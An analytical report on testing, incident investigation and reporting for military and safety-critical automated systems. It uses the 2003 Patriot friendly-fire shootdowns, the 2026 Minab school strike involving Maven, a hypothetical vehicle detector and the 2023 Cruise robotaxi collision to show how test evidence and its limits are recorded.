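Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

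The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C as its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier. White died instantly. This time the system had apparently classed the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might not have saved him. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

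The Patriot did very well against the missiles it was meant to stop. Crews engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board task force counted eight successes and one probable success. On these figures, Patriots fired at nine hostile targets and two friendly ones, so 82% of their targets were hostile. Testers who tried the system only against missiles could not have discovered that it would also engage friendly targets.

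### What the RAF inquiry found

The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. As far as the inquiry could tell, the software applied its criteria as written. It could have passed verification, but it failed validation in airspace where friendly jets regularly descended towards a base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

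The crew's IFF check was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed to them. The computer already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a missile, so getting no reply to a challenge gave the crew little independent confirmation.

The Tornado did not identify itself by IFF because its system had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit display may not have warned the crew. Ground staff had found Mode 4 working before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during its mission. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

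The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. But if the power supply had failed, the Tornado might have been unable to answer in either mode, and the Mode 1 check would have failed too.

The crew were also isolated because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

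The training taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It covered threats in general and included little about Iraq's weapons or how to spot a false alarm. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. The crew's trust in the system can be called *automation bias*, but they did what the army had taught them.

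US Central Command also investigated. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported its conclusion that the IFF failure had led the Patriot to misidentify the jet. The investigators found that the crew had followed the rules, and they found no negligence. The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves among the causes. Five of its eight groups of contributing factors concerned the Patriot and how the army used it. Someone who read only the American announcement could reasonably have concluded that some British transponders needed repair and the Patriot needed no changes.

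### How rare errors became likely

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile the Patriots engaged. This is the same base-rate problem the vehicle detector had in the town, on a much larger scale. The Defense Science Board task force estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable failure could cause a shootdown.

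If each of 60 fire units had observed every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. A system that wrongly fired once in a million observations would then have attacked two or three friendly aircraft. The real number of observations is unknown, and no single battery could see the whole theatre, but the calculation shows how demanding the requirement was.

It would also have been very hard to test. If the error rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be

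(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *n* is about three million, so testers would need about that many trials without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a million. Nobody can fly that many test sorties. Simulation could run that many trials, but they would have to include a landing jet with a dead transponder and a Patriot battery with no link to headquarters, because the system would have scored very well on a million simulated flights with working transponders.

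### What changed after 2003

The task force proposed changes to the system, its operators and the equipment around it, while the RAF concentrated on its own aircraft and on coordination with the Americans.

| Problem in 2003 | Remedy that reviewers recommended |
|---|---|
| Mode 4 performed poorly | Find and fix the faults, and set up safe return corridors for aircraft |
| A Tornado's IFF could fail without a cockpit warning | Change the warning to cover every kind of failure, and challenge each aircraft after take-off |
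| Batteries had a poor picture of the airspace | Improve the links between air defence systems |
| Operators had little control over a largely automatic system | Give them more oversight, with new software, displays and training |

By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the RAF's recommendations. I think the check after take-off is the best of them as a re-test, because it tests the transponder in the air, where it has to work.

 

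The American changes took longer. The task force expected the Patriot to migrate to a successor system by about 2015 and wanted the army to keep upgrading it until then. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recorded that soldiers tested a later software version in a user test that began in May 2012 and ended with a second regression test in January 2013. This shows that the army re-tested its updates, but not whether it had fixed the faults of 2003.

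An operator who questions every track may be too slow to stop a real missile, and the task force expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft arriving together. It still recommended more operator oversight, because a largely automatic protocol had been poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### What targeters assumed about Minab

The American targeting system listed a site in Minab, in southern Iran, as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, which it had once been. The fullest account of how the outdated listing remained in the system is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

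Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances between the school and the neighbouring base, apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. Officials told Bloomberg that the school operated openly. The building's use had changed but its label in the database had not, so anyone who relied on the label was using outdated information.

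### The strike and its toll

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds. Bloomberg reported that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and called it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

Other counts are somewhat higher. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported more than 165 deaths, and CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?* cited Iranian media reports of roughly 170. The United States has not published its own count.

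### What officials told Bloomberg about the investigation

Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation described a series of missed opportunities rather than one disastrous decision. They spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. Their accounts deserve weight because they had seen the evidence, but they chose what to share, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the report.

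The first failure was outdated intelligence. Some American analysts had noticed that the site was changing, and one logged remarks about it as early as 2019. But the system that held those remarks was not connected to the main military intelligence database used in targeting, so for about seven years the warning did not reach it. Better image analysis would not have solved this problem, because the analyst had already seen the changes.

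The second was haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials said this left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. People involved in the review said software had cut much of that work to several minutes.

The third was a shortage of people whose job was to look for civilians. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team went from ten people to one. The Biden administration had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021.

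If a basic check took ten minutes, one person working without a break would need almost seven days to check 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would need about 17 hours.

Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to leave the teams out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. A review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings and looking for less risky ways to strike. The officials did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the school, and a reviewer using the same outdated database might well have missed the school.

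In November, Representative Thomas Massie went further, alleging in a resolution to impeach Hegseth that dismantling these safeguards had led to the strike. Hegseth called the charges policy disagreements. The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, blocking it for the time being, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. Neither the allegation nor the vote adds evidence about what caused the strike.

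### What staff expected of Maven

The process centred on Palantir's *Maven Smart System*, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps commanders plan and coordinate operations. Staff entered the Minab site into it with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Patriot crews had trusted their system because they were trained to, but nobody has shown that Maven's users were told it would check the age of the data.

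A Palantir spokesperson replied that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was Palantir's responsibility, and said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts provide.

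Palantir's reply is compatible with the officials' account, because the officials described misplaced reliance on the software, not a malfunction. But if the contract never required Maven to flag old data, the software could have met its specification while its users depended on a check that did not exist. That would be a failure of validation, which a tester could have found by asking staff what they thought the software would catch and then giving it a site with an outdated label.

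### The UN findings

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran examined the strike separately and concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times reported that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people.

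The mission's 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The Defense Department declined to comment. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address the mission's point about verification.

The public evidence about Minab thus varies a good deal in how far anyone can check it.

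| Claim | Source | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Walls separated the school from the base by 2017 | Analysis of commercial satellite images | The images |
| The United States failed to verify the target adequately | UN fact-finding mission | The mission's report |
| An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019 | Bloomberg's reporting | No published document |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Anonymous officials | No published document |
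| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials | No published document |
| There is no evidence that Maven was at fault | Palantir | No published logs |

### What changed after the strike

Palantir has since built tools into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how well the tools work without knowing how many anomalies they missed. They could also strengthen the expectation that misled staff, if users now assume that the intelligence on any target without a warning is up to date.

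Central Command says it is improving its work on civilian harm. It held a symposium on the subject in October with technical experts and some allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The symposium does not make up for the nine missing reviewers, and no public announcement suggests that the command has replaced them.

Nothing public shows whether the Pentagon used the Minab findings when it revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine provides for AI systems that act while people monitor them, which is hard to reconcile with the lesson of the Patriot. The crew that shot down the Tornado was monitoring a largely automatic system. Monitoring can work if people have the time, information and training to disagree with the machine, but the Patriot crew had very little of all three.

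### Has the Pentagon released its report?

No release seems to have happened by early December 2026, a month after the midterm elections, and Congress does not appear to have compelled one.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Earlier news reports said that by early March a preliminary review had found US responsibility likely. The full investigation started that month. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relayed a CNN report, reported that the results were still unpublished. By the autumn, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing.

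In October, people familiar with the matter said that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had not made a final decision on timing.

In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian casualties in Iran.

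The most promising route is the annual defence policy bill. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, and a report given to the committee may never reach the public. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the release of other investigations into civilian harm.

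Neither text was law in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Negotiators were still working on it later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats won both chambers in the elections and will control the committees from 3 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. They will then have more power to demand the report, whether or not the bill passes.

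### The case for secrecy and what it costs

There are legitimate reasons to keep parts of the report secret. It may reveal what American satellites can see, how analysts learn about Iranian bases and which sites remain on target lists. Those details would be especially valuable to Iran if the fighting resumed. Witnesses may also speak more openly if they don't expect their words to be published.

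A nine-month delay is not unusual. The RAF published its summary about 14 months after the Tornado's loss, and the American task force published its own in January 2005, almost two years after the war. British investigators finished an inquiry into a friendly-fire attack on a Royal Marine landing craft in December 2003, but the report did not appear until February 2006, according to the Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report*.

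These reasons are a better case for removing details than for publishing nothing. The Defense Science Board kept its full Patriot report classified but released a short summary of the main failures and remedies. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* page, officials write non-technical summaries for Parliament after an inquiry into a serious accident. Britain's Tornado summary disclosed more than the Patriot one, including the broad classification criteria, the missing codes and the faulty transponder, all of which other forces could check in their own systems.

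Without an equivalent for Minab, other users of Maven cannot tell which failure to look for. At least three explanations fit the public accounts:

- Maven had no access to the 2019 remarks, so it could not have flagged the conflict.
- Maven had the date of the intelligence but did not display it clearly.
- Maven displayed the date, and hurried staff overlooked it or assumed that someone else had checked.

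The first calls for connecting databases, the second for improving the display, and the third for more time or more reviewers. An ally that bought the software and guessed the wrong one could spend a year on a fix that would not have saved the school. Outsiders also don't know whether the Pentagon has searched its database for other sites with the same problem, which is the most urgent question if American forces are still using it.

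Publication would not guarantee answers. In December, reporters obtained the army's report on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. Investigators concluded that the army had made every effort to prevent the deaths, although some soldiers had described the site's shortcomings in sworn statements, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*. The report is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 of them blank, and contains little about what the army should do better. A candid six-page report like the RAF's would be more useful to anyone trying to prevent another Minab.

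## How does a finding from the field change the tests and the system?

Even if the Pentagon published its Minab report, other users of Maven would still have to correct the weakness and show that the correction worked. The smaller case of the bus, which the vehicle detector flagged as a missile launcher and an analyst approved in six seconds, shows the steps. After its review, the unit made changes that help analysts catch the next error, but the detector still mistakes some buses for launchers.

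### From a wrong alert to a repair

The unit first has to save the evidence, before an engineer updates the software or the drone records over its video. Kwik suggests that design standards could require AI systems to log every input and output, much as flight recorders do in airliners. An automatic log also makes it harder for people to agree on a convenient story afterwards.

The commander then has to decide, before anyone knows the cause, whether to keep using the detector. Kwik discusses a hypothetical case in which drones killed civilians, and he accepts several responses. One commander grounds the drones, another flies them only after extra surveillance finds no local civilians, and a third uses them only in defence. He rejects a fourth commander's choice to keep flying them wherever nobody is wearing distinctive clothing, because the link to clothing is still only a guess. Commanders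 should act on the broadest plausible explanation until evidence narrows it. In the case of the bus, the unit could require a second image for every "missile launcher" alert, whatever the vehicle or the time of day.

Engineers next try to reproduce the failure by running the saved software on the saved images. If the software labels the bus a launcher again, they can vary the angle and the light one at a time. If it labels the bus correctly, the detector may have received bad input that day, such as video degraded by a weak radio link.

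| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Other buses seen from that angle get the same wrong label | Retrain the model |
| Data | Some training images of buses carry the label "launcher" | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Interface | The detector's confidence was low, but the screen did not show it | Change the display |
| Training | Analysts did not know that roof racks confuse the detector | Teach them to look for roof racks |
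| Procedure | Analysts had no time to open a second image | Limit the queue |

Several of these can be true at once, so the investigators should not stop at the first one they confirm.

Other units' copies of the model have the same flaw, so the investigators also search those units' logs. Kwik wants reports to pass between units as well as up to headquarters, where someone can see the pattern. Suppose the search finds 8,000 sightings of buses, and the detector labeled 40 of them as launchers, or one in 200. The army decides the error rate must be below one in 1,000. The developer retrains the model, testers check it, an official decides whether to lift the restriction, and every unit that has the detector learns what changed.

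### Who should make each decision

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Restrict or suspend use | The commander whose unit uses the detector |
| Establish the cause | An investigator from outside both the unit and the developer, with help from each |
| Design the correction | The developer |
| Judge whether the correction works | Testers with data the developer has not seen |
| Return the detector to full use | The official who approved it and answers for the risk |

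The developer knows the model best and can usually repair it fastest. But a developer who made all five decisions would be judging its own work with a contract at stake. Its engineers would also tend to test the explanation they based the repair on, so their tests would miss whatever the repair missed. The unit is biased too, because it would rather blame the software than an analyst who took six seconds. AI companies that pause their own models after an incident often make nearly all of these decisions themselves.

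If soldiers need the repaired detector before the testers finish, the commander could use it with the second-image rule still in force. An autonomous weapon may also need new approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09 if the repair substantially changes its algorithm.

### How field cases enter the test data

The developer can train on the 40 images of wrongly labelled buses, and the testers can use them to check the repair, but the same image cannot serve both purposes. A model could memorise all 40 images, label every one correctly, and still mislabel one in 200 of the buses it processes next week. Even if the engineers never train on an image, it is no longer independent evidence once they have adjusted the model until it labels that image correctly.

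Under the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, developers may see the training data, the tuning data and an ordinary test set, but testers must withhold the *independent test set* from them. This set has no item in common with the other data and should include both familiar and new conditions. The manual lists adding to the independent set over time only as something that testing "may include", although it says that planning documents should define how the set grows.

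Testers should therefore divide new field cases before the developer sees them. They might give the developer 20 of the buses for the repair and keep 20. All the images of one bus must go in the same group, because a frame taken a second later is almost the same picture. The 20 they keep can show whether the repair works on similar buses, but they are far too few to establish a rate of one in 1,000.

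Adding only failures to the test set creates another problem. Suppose the independent set has 1,000 images that represent normal traffic, and the testers add 100 field images that the old model got wrong.

| | Old model correct | Repaired model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 representative images | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |
| 100 known failures | 0 (0%) | 80 (80%) |
| All 1,100 images | 950 (86%) | 1,000 (91%) |

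The repair has lowered accuracy in normal traffic from 95% to 92%, because the retrained model gets 30 other vehicles wrong, even though it seems to raise accuracy on the combined set from 86% to 91%. The known failures also include only errors that someone noticed, so they may leave out trucks the detector missed. The testers should score known failures separately, as a regression test, and add a random sample of field images to the main set, including those the detector got right.

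Even a withheld test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers learn something about it from each score. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that are all correct 95% of the time and tests each one on the same 1,000 images. If their errors vary independently, the highest score will typically be about 96.3% by luck alone. Testers can slow this decline by reporting only a pass or a fail, limiting the number of attempts and replacing images regularly.

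### What 2,995 clean trials cost

How many buses must the repaired detector get right before the army can believe that it mistakes fewer than one in 1,000? The calculation works as it did for the Patriot. For 95% confidence, a detector with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 must have at most a 5% chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

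The testers therefore need 2,995 trials without a single failure. If they planned to allow one failure, they would need 4,742. How long this takes depends mostly on what counts as a trial. The times below are illustrative.

| Kind of trial | Time for each | Time for 2,995 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the software on a stored image with a known answer | 1 second | 50 minutes |
| Find and label a new image | 2 minutes | 100 hours |
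| Fly a drone over a real bus | 20 minutes | 998 hours, or 125 eight-hour days |

The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 frames of ten buses are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

Some good repairs will fail this test. A detector that mistakes one bus in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. A detector that mistakes one in 10,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test on new versions until one passes weakens the evidence. If each new version still mistakes one bus in 1,000, and testers use fresh images each time, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

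### When earlier evidence survives a repair

Suppose the old detector had already passed 2,000 trials with buses. The testers can count those trials and run only 995 more if the repair could not have changed any of the earlier results. A retrained model may behave differently on every image, so after retraining they have to run all the trials again.

| Repair | Earlier evidence that still holds | What testers must repeat |
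|---|---|---|
| New screen, identical model | The model's accuracy on images | Trials with analysts |
| Higher alert threshold, identical model | The stored confidence scores, from which testers can recalculate errors | Trials with analysts, who now see fewer alerts |
| Corrected map | Tests that did not use the map | Tests that did |
| Retrained model | The images and their correct answers | The detector's results on them, and a selection of live trials |

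Testers should check that two supposedly identical models are the same, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of their files. The earlier results must also still apply to current conditions.

After retraining a system, testers can use *differential testing*, one of the methods the Department of Defense manual mentions, to reduce how much they check by hand. They run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. Suppose two versions of a detector each label 100,000 vehicles as military or civilian and disagree about 400. Checking only those 400 takes about 13 hours at two minutes each, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000. If the new version is right about 300 of the 400 and the old version is right about the other 100, the new version makes 200 fewer errors. Testers still don't know how many errors the versions share, because they haven't checked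 the vehicles on which both agree.

### The Cruise collision

A company can find the cause of a problem, write a repair and still fail at much of the rest of its response, as Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. One of its driverless cars was crossing an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

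Cruise (2024) later filed an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's utilities commission, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The collision software used its last track of the object to work out where the car had been hit. The laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact. If it had classed the crash as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was also in the outermost lane already, where it could have stopped, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge.

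Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that there was more to repair. The car had sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, and moved again without waiting for a remote operator. He also says the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Exponent's summary is more doubtful about this. At 18.4 mph, hard braking at 0.8 g takes about 14 feet, which leaves the car roughly a quarter of a second to react, so whether it could have stopped in time depends on how quickly one expects a computer to react.

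The records existed within hours, but they reached people slowly. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and at least one remote operator saw the car pulling over. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28. By the time Cruise met regulators later that morning, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging, and it was listed in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". Cruise's staff tried to play the video for the regulators, but the connection kept failing. They waited for questions, but the regulators asked none about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also left it out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

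Quinn Emanuel, the firm hired by Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone, but it did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's milder account.

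California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covers 950 vehicles. The company had spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the software on its supervised test cars and promised to do the same for the driverless ones before they returned to the road.

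Cruise's recall report gives one result for the update, that the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". That check was necessary, but the engineers had designed the update to fix that incident. To show by driving alone that such collisions now happened less than once in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without one. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would take over ten months. Cruise therefore had to rely on simulation, and the report does not give the number of simulated collisions in which the updated software kept the car stationary.

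NHTSA had opened its investigation to learn whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a search of 2,759 reports, which included five collisions with pedestrians, three of which involved injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating. The recall did not cover Koopman's points about what the car did before the impact.

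In a separate case about sudden braking, Cruise twice showed NHTSA its updated software in 2024, and the agency still asked for a recall, Smart Cities Dive reported. NHTSA had also collected information from five other operators. A regulator can use such information to compare operators, which a developer with only its own data cannot do.

After the collision, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in the criminal case and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its crash reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 fine from the utilities commission. All three penalties were for what Cruise told officials rather than for how its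 car drove.

### Duties to report serious incidents

A standing NHTSA order on automated vehicles required Cruise to report the crash. Article 73 of the EU AI Act creates a wider duty. The provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authority about a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must report once it has established that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A company or public body that uses the system must inform the provider immediately if it identifies a serious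 incident. These duties depend on the high-risk category, so they should take effect only with the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027.

American rules on medical devices are older. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or about a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The limit is five working days when urgent action is necessary to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they don't have to report malfunctions.

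The word "malfunction" fits learned software badly, because it means that a device failed to meet its specification or perform as intended. Suppose a radiologist catches a tumour missed by a program that finds 90% of them. The manufacturer could argue that the program performed as specified, since it was expected from testing to miss one in ten. A drop to 80% would be a malfunction, but a single missed tumour would not be enough to detect it.

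The reports that do arrive often leave out what an investigator needs. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) traced 82% of 266 events to problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Problems with how people used the device made up 7%, but were about four times as likely to involve harm. The share of input problems may be so large partly because people are more likely to notice and report a blurred scan than a plausible wrong answer.

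### Why reports fail to arrive

People have good reasons to keep quiet. The analyst who approved the bus in six seconds may expect punishment. Commanders can be legally safer if they don't know about a risk. According to Kwik, doing nothing becomes unreasonable only once a risk is foreseeable, and someone who did not know of a risk cannot have the guilty mind that a crime requires. A cynical commander could conclude that it is better not to collect reports.

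Aviation has a partial remedy. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports within ten days. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes, which limits how far it can protect serious negligence. An army could copy this for near misses like the bus, where it loses little by forgiving the analyst and could learn a lot.

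Secrecy can stop a report even when its author wants to send it. The bus footage may reveal where the drone was and how good its camera is, so the unit cannot simply send it to a commercial developer. Privacy has a similar effect. Cruise told the contractor who had the photographs to bring in his phone instead of posting them in the usual channel, and he assumed this was for the injured woman's sake. In both cases, a few cleared investigators could examine the originals and pass on a description or an edited copy.

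Unclear causes also delay reports. An officer who doesn't know whether the software, the map or the analyst was at fault may not see the bus case as an AI incident. In Kwik's example of the chatbot that approved civilian targets, a month passed before an outside organisation exposed the pattern. Reporting rules work better if they require officers to report the outcome first, such as "the system's label was wrong", and leave the cause to investigators.

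Contracts can also prevent testers from getting evidence. If the developer owns the logs and the trained model, the army may have to ask permission to investigate its own detector. The Department of Defense manual makes the programme manager responsible for ensuring that testers have the developer's datasets, the trained models and the rights to use them. It also tells test organisations to help draft the contract terms on access to this material. The army has to secure those terms before it signs, because the developer has the strongest reason to withhold the material after a serious failure.

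## How should the limits of testing be recorded and passed to users?

Suppose a new analyst joins the unit a month after the developer repaired the detector that mistook buses for missile launchers. The analyst took no part in the tests or the after-action review, so they can learn what the army found out about the detector only from a document, a screen, a course or a colleague.

### What a useful record contains

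Before relying on a system, users need to know whether the test evidence covers what they are about to do. A record that answers this question needs:

- the exact software version and the date of the tests;
- the intended use, including who operates the system and what they do with its output;
- the tested conditions, in terms that a user can observe;
- the results, with the number of trials and the range of uncertainty;
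- known failures, including those that users found in the field;
- the conditions that nobody has tested;
- what the testers assumed about the incoming data and the operators;
- the re-test triggers, and whom to tell when one occurs.

Testers can easily leave assumptions out of the record because they may not have noticed making them. If the analysts in the trials never had more than two alerts waiting, the record should include that. It should also list checks that the software does not make. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and a note where they would see it might have corrected them.

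Vague wording in a test record can make an untested condition look tested. The testers in Kwik's drone case could truthfully have written "regional clothing: tested", which would have reassured a commander even though they had missed the camera angle that mattered. Testers can't list every condition, because they don't know in advance which ones matter, but they can keep the details of each test image, such as camera angle and time of day. If someone later suspects that a condition causes problems, they can check whether the tests covered it.

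### Why "not tested" differs from "tested and found weak"

An empty cell in a table of results could mean that the detector did badly or that nobody tried it, and a hurried reader may assume that all is well. Suppose the test team has these results:

| Condition | Alerts correct | 95% interval | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, desert | 450 of 500 | 87–92% | Tested, 90% correct |
| Dusk | 12 of 20 | 39–78% | Tested and found weak |
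| Haze | 5 of 5 | 57–100% | Tested too little to tell |
| Night | No trials | None | Not tested |

A detector that is right only 60% of the time in haze would still get five out of five about 8% of the time. Recording the haze result as "five of five" is therefore less misleading than recording it as "100%", which doesn't show how small the test was.

At dusk, a commander can plan for about four in ten alerts to be wrong and require a second image for each alert while the developer works on a repair. No one has measured the detector's performance at night, so the next step there is a test. If the record described both conditions as "reduced performance in low light", a reader could easily conclude that someone had tested the detector at night and found its performance tolerable.

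### A specimen for the vehicle detector

The statement below would fit on a page. The version number and the details of the trials are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Vehicle detector, version 3.2. Tests ended on 14 May. |
| Intended use | Helps trained analysts find military vehicles on open roads. An analyst checks every alert against a second image. |
| Tested conditions | Daylight drone images of desert roads, from 1,000 to 2,000 metres. Of the 2,500 vehicles, 20% were military. |
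| Results | 450 of 500 alerts were correct: 90% (95% interval 87.1 to 92.3%). The detector missed 50 of the 500 military vehicles. |
| Found weak | At dusk, 12 of 20 alerts were correct. In field use, the detector labelled 40 of 8,000 buses as missile launchers. |
| Not tested | Night, snow, decoys, and areas with few military vehicles. |
| Assumptions | The video is sharp and has no missing frames. No analyst has more than two alerts waiting. |
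| Outside the tested conditions | Do not identify a vehicle as military because of an alert. Do not treat a road without alerts as clear. Tell the duty officer and log the conditions. |
| Test again if | The software, camera, region or use changes; the weekly review raises an alarm; or the detector flags fewer than one vehicle in ten over a week. |
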